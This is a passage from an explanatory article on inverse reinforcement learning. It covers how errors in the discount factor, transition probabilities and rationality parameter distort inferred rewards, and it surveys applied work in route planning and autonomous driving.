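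| Rewards of the three actions | Compared with | Squared distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 20, 10 | 1,134 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 13, 12, 11 | 300 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01, 0, −0.01 | −0.01, 0, 0.01 | 0.0008 | 1 |

If the STARC distance between two rewards is small, optimising one instead of the other is guaranteed to lose only a small fraction of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. There is always some change of policy that improves return under one reward but substantially reduces it under the other when the distance is large. Both guarantees hold only for the transition probabilities and discount factor used to compute the distance.

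The 2024 paper uses this measure to quantify the harm that even a tiny error in the discount factor can do. One of its examples has a direct route and a detour with two legs. The example starts with any reward, adds 990 to the first leg of the detour and subtracts 1,000 from the second. A demonstrator with γ = 0.99 values the change at 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0 and behaves exactly as before. An observer who assumes γ = 0.98 values it at 10, which may be enough to change which route is better.

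The demonstrator's behaviour is the same for both rewards, so the observer draws the same conclusion in both cases. If the two rewards are nearly opposite under the observer's discount factor, this conclusion must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them. The paper proves that almost no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5. (The paper describes 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, but by its formula 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart.)

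Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem and can even reverse a preference. In the paper's example, a step to the right on a grid is equally likely to end straight ahead, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of 1 for every outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. If the observer wrongly believes that every step goes straight, moving right appears to earn 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

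The paper also proves that no continuous demonstrator model, including Boltzmann-rationality, guarantees that a small enough change in the policy will produce only a small STARC error. Someone who slightly prefers action 1 might choose it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.5%. An error of one percentage point then reverses the inferred preference. If these are the only choices at stake, the absolute loss is also tiny, but the STARC error is large because it measures the loss relative to an equally tiny range.

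### How both analyses can be right

Most of the disagreement comes from which reward functions the observer considers. Suppose a person can reach a waypoint worth 1 after five steps or a goal worth θ after fifteen. The person has γ = 0.97, β = 1 and θ = 3, but the observer assumes γ = 0.98. If only θ is unknown, the observer matches the person's choices with θ = 2.63, a modest error like the one in the gridworld of Hong and colleagues. If the reward of every step is unknown, the observer can also match the choices with huge rewards that almost cancel, and these rewards may be almost entirely wrong.

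In the detour example, a reward change of about 1,000 produced a difference of 10. If the rewards were limited so that no change could exceed 1, the difference could not exceed 0.01.

The two analyses also differ in their guarantees. Hong and colleagues bound an average error and assume that only one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate require the guarantee to hold for every pair of rewards, so one bad pair breaks it. They criticise the squared distance, the assumption of a single best reward and strong log-concavity, which they call opaque. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three as limitations. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restricted set still contains the true reward.

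The bound on the average error is therefore the more relevant guide for a driving reward with a few meaningful weights, as long as the data can identify those weights. The negative results are a much greater concern for a neural network that can assign any reward to any transition. However, a short list of features may leave out something the driver cares about.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

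Correcting one parameter of the demonstrator model is easier than building a new model. Ghosal and colleagues studied demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, where a person halts a robot partway through its plan. The Boltzmann formula describes all three, each with its own set of options. The probability of a stop at step t is proportional to exp(β times the reward collected up to t).

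People may give one kind of feedback carefully and another clumsily, so a single β can be too high for demonstrations and too low for comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues gave each simulated person four known rewards to optimise, collected five responses for each reward, and estimated β as the value that made the responses most probable. The average error in β was about 0.05 for each kind of feedback.

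The value of β also affects which question to ask. In a simplified version of an example from their appendix, a person cares about one of five features, either positively or negatively. A demonstration is a choice among 20 options. Two of them concern each feature and ten are irrelevant. A comparison offers the two options for a single feature, which the observer has to guess. The table gives the expected reduction in log loss from one response:

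| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 0.14 |

A careful person picks the best of the 20 options, which reveals nearly everything. A noisy person often picks an irrelevant option, so a narrower question works better for them, even though it usually concerns the wrong feature. An observer with the wrong β may therefore both misread the answers and ask the wrong questions.

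In the test with seven people, fitting β gave a statistically significant benefit for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34). People gave the demonstrations under time pressure, but they had no time limit for the comparisons and answered them almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the observer chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001). These p-values appear to have been calculated as if the 35 trials were independent, although each person contributed five, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest. Fitting β also helped in a small simulator with a three-lane road, both for myopic drivers and for drivers with the extremal bias.

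*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduces IRLEED, a method that doesn't need known rewards. It gives each demonstrator i a separate β and a personal deviation ε_i from a shared reward θ, then estimates all of them together. On a grid with simulated demonstrators, its policies did 30% better on average than those from a standard maximum-entropy method. IRLEED can't detect a bias that everyone shares, because behaviour depends only on the sum θ + ε_i. If the true θ is 2 and three people act as if it were 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, the natural estimate is 3. A shared tendency to misjudge gravity, like the Lunar Lander players', would end up in the estimate of θ.

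IRLEED also made good use of mixed data in Atari games. Trained on both simulated expert play and recordings of people, it scored 910 in Space Invaders, compared with 755 for IQ-Learn on the same data and 768 for IRLEED on the expert play alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred rewards only on the grid, since rewards in complex environments are hard to interpret. The Atari scores therefore show that the method learned to play better, but not whether it inferred the players' rewards correctly.

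### Google Maps and the Las Vegas Strip

Applications on real roads have the same limitation on a far larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) learns route preferences from hundreds of millions of trips on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. Compressing the network and splitting it by region makes the computation feasible. The planner remains a problem because a stochastic policy that spreads probability over many routes is more robust than a deterministic planner that finds the single best route, but needs much more computation.

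The paper's method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the stochastic policy up to a chosen planning horizon and the less compute-intensive planner beyond it. Unlike in the lane-changing example, rewards past the horizon still count, and the horizon limits only how far ahead the model includes randomness. The learned policy improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide.

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that controls a car using a learned reward. After tests in simulation and on closed courses, DriveIRL drove along the Las Vegas Strip among heavy traffic, aggressive drivers and passengers getting in and out of cars. With its separate safety filter switched off, it drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. A trained operator took over where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones, and twice because of undesired behaviour.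 Two events are too few to estimate a rate, since they are consistent with one intervention for undesired behaviour every 1.2 miles or every 36 miles.

Both systems show that reward learning can produce useful behaviour in environments where exact inference is infeasible, but their learned rewards could not be compared with the true ones.

### Good predictions from the wrong reward

Whether that comparison matters depends on the purpose of learning the reward. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces two motives, modeling how people and animals learn and building agents that perform well, back to Ng and Russell's work in 2000. A wrong reward is harmless if an agent only has to imitate good driving and drives well, but it is a failure if the aim is to find out what people want.

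A route choice shows how the two goals come apart. The motorway takes 20 minutes and has 2 turns, and the back road takes 25 minutes and has 10 turns. One candidate reward is −0.4 per minute, the other −0.25 per turn. With β = 1, they predict the following shares of drivers on the motorway:

| Reward | Ordinary day | Day with a 15-minute jam on the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers care only about time | 88% | 2% |
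| Drivers care only about turns | 88% | 88% |

Held-out trips from ordinary days can't distinguish the two rewards, however many there are, but trips from the day of the jam can if drivers know about it. If drivers care only about time but haven't heard of the jam, 88% still take the motorway. An observer who assumes they know about the jam then concludes that they care only about turns. This reward predicts the traffic correctly on both kinds of day, but an app that uses it will send people into the jam and add ten minutes to their trips.

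Accurate predictions are therefore evidence for the reward and the demonstrator model together, under the conditions tested, but they don't show that each is correct on its own. In an extreme case, Shah and colleagues tested methods with learned planners and found that the one that best predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves inferred almost worthless rewards. Varied conditions narrow the possible rewards if the demonstrator model is right. The survey cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can guarantee transfer, even if they don't fully identify the reward.

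A learned reward can include parts unrelated to preferences, as recent work on simulated traffic shows. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) applies AIRL, which derives the reward from a classifier, to recordings of real driving. It observes that a stronger classifier gives the simulated drivers less incentive to avoid collisions and stay on the road, although the best possible behaviour is to match the recordings however strong the classifier is.

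The likely reason is that a collision ends the episode. If the classifier recognises generated driving easily and the average reward is −1 per step, a driver with 50 steps left can avoid a loss of 50 by crashing, whereas if the average is +1, crashing gives up a reward of 50. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference when the task never ends, but it does when the driver can end it. The paper's remedy is to shift the rewards until their average reaches a chosen target. This may well produce more realistic traffic, but the apparent dislike of crashing then depends partly on the designer's target and can't be read as the recorded drivers' preference.

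An experimenter can set the true reward and compare the inferred reward with it. In the highway game that Kim, Jeong and colleagues analysed, players earned points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed, and a collision ended the episode. An inferred reward can be checked against these points only if the players wanted nothing else. A player who disliked crashing for its own sake, for example, would have a different reward. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their calibration, which relies on people adopting the reward that the experimenter gives them.
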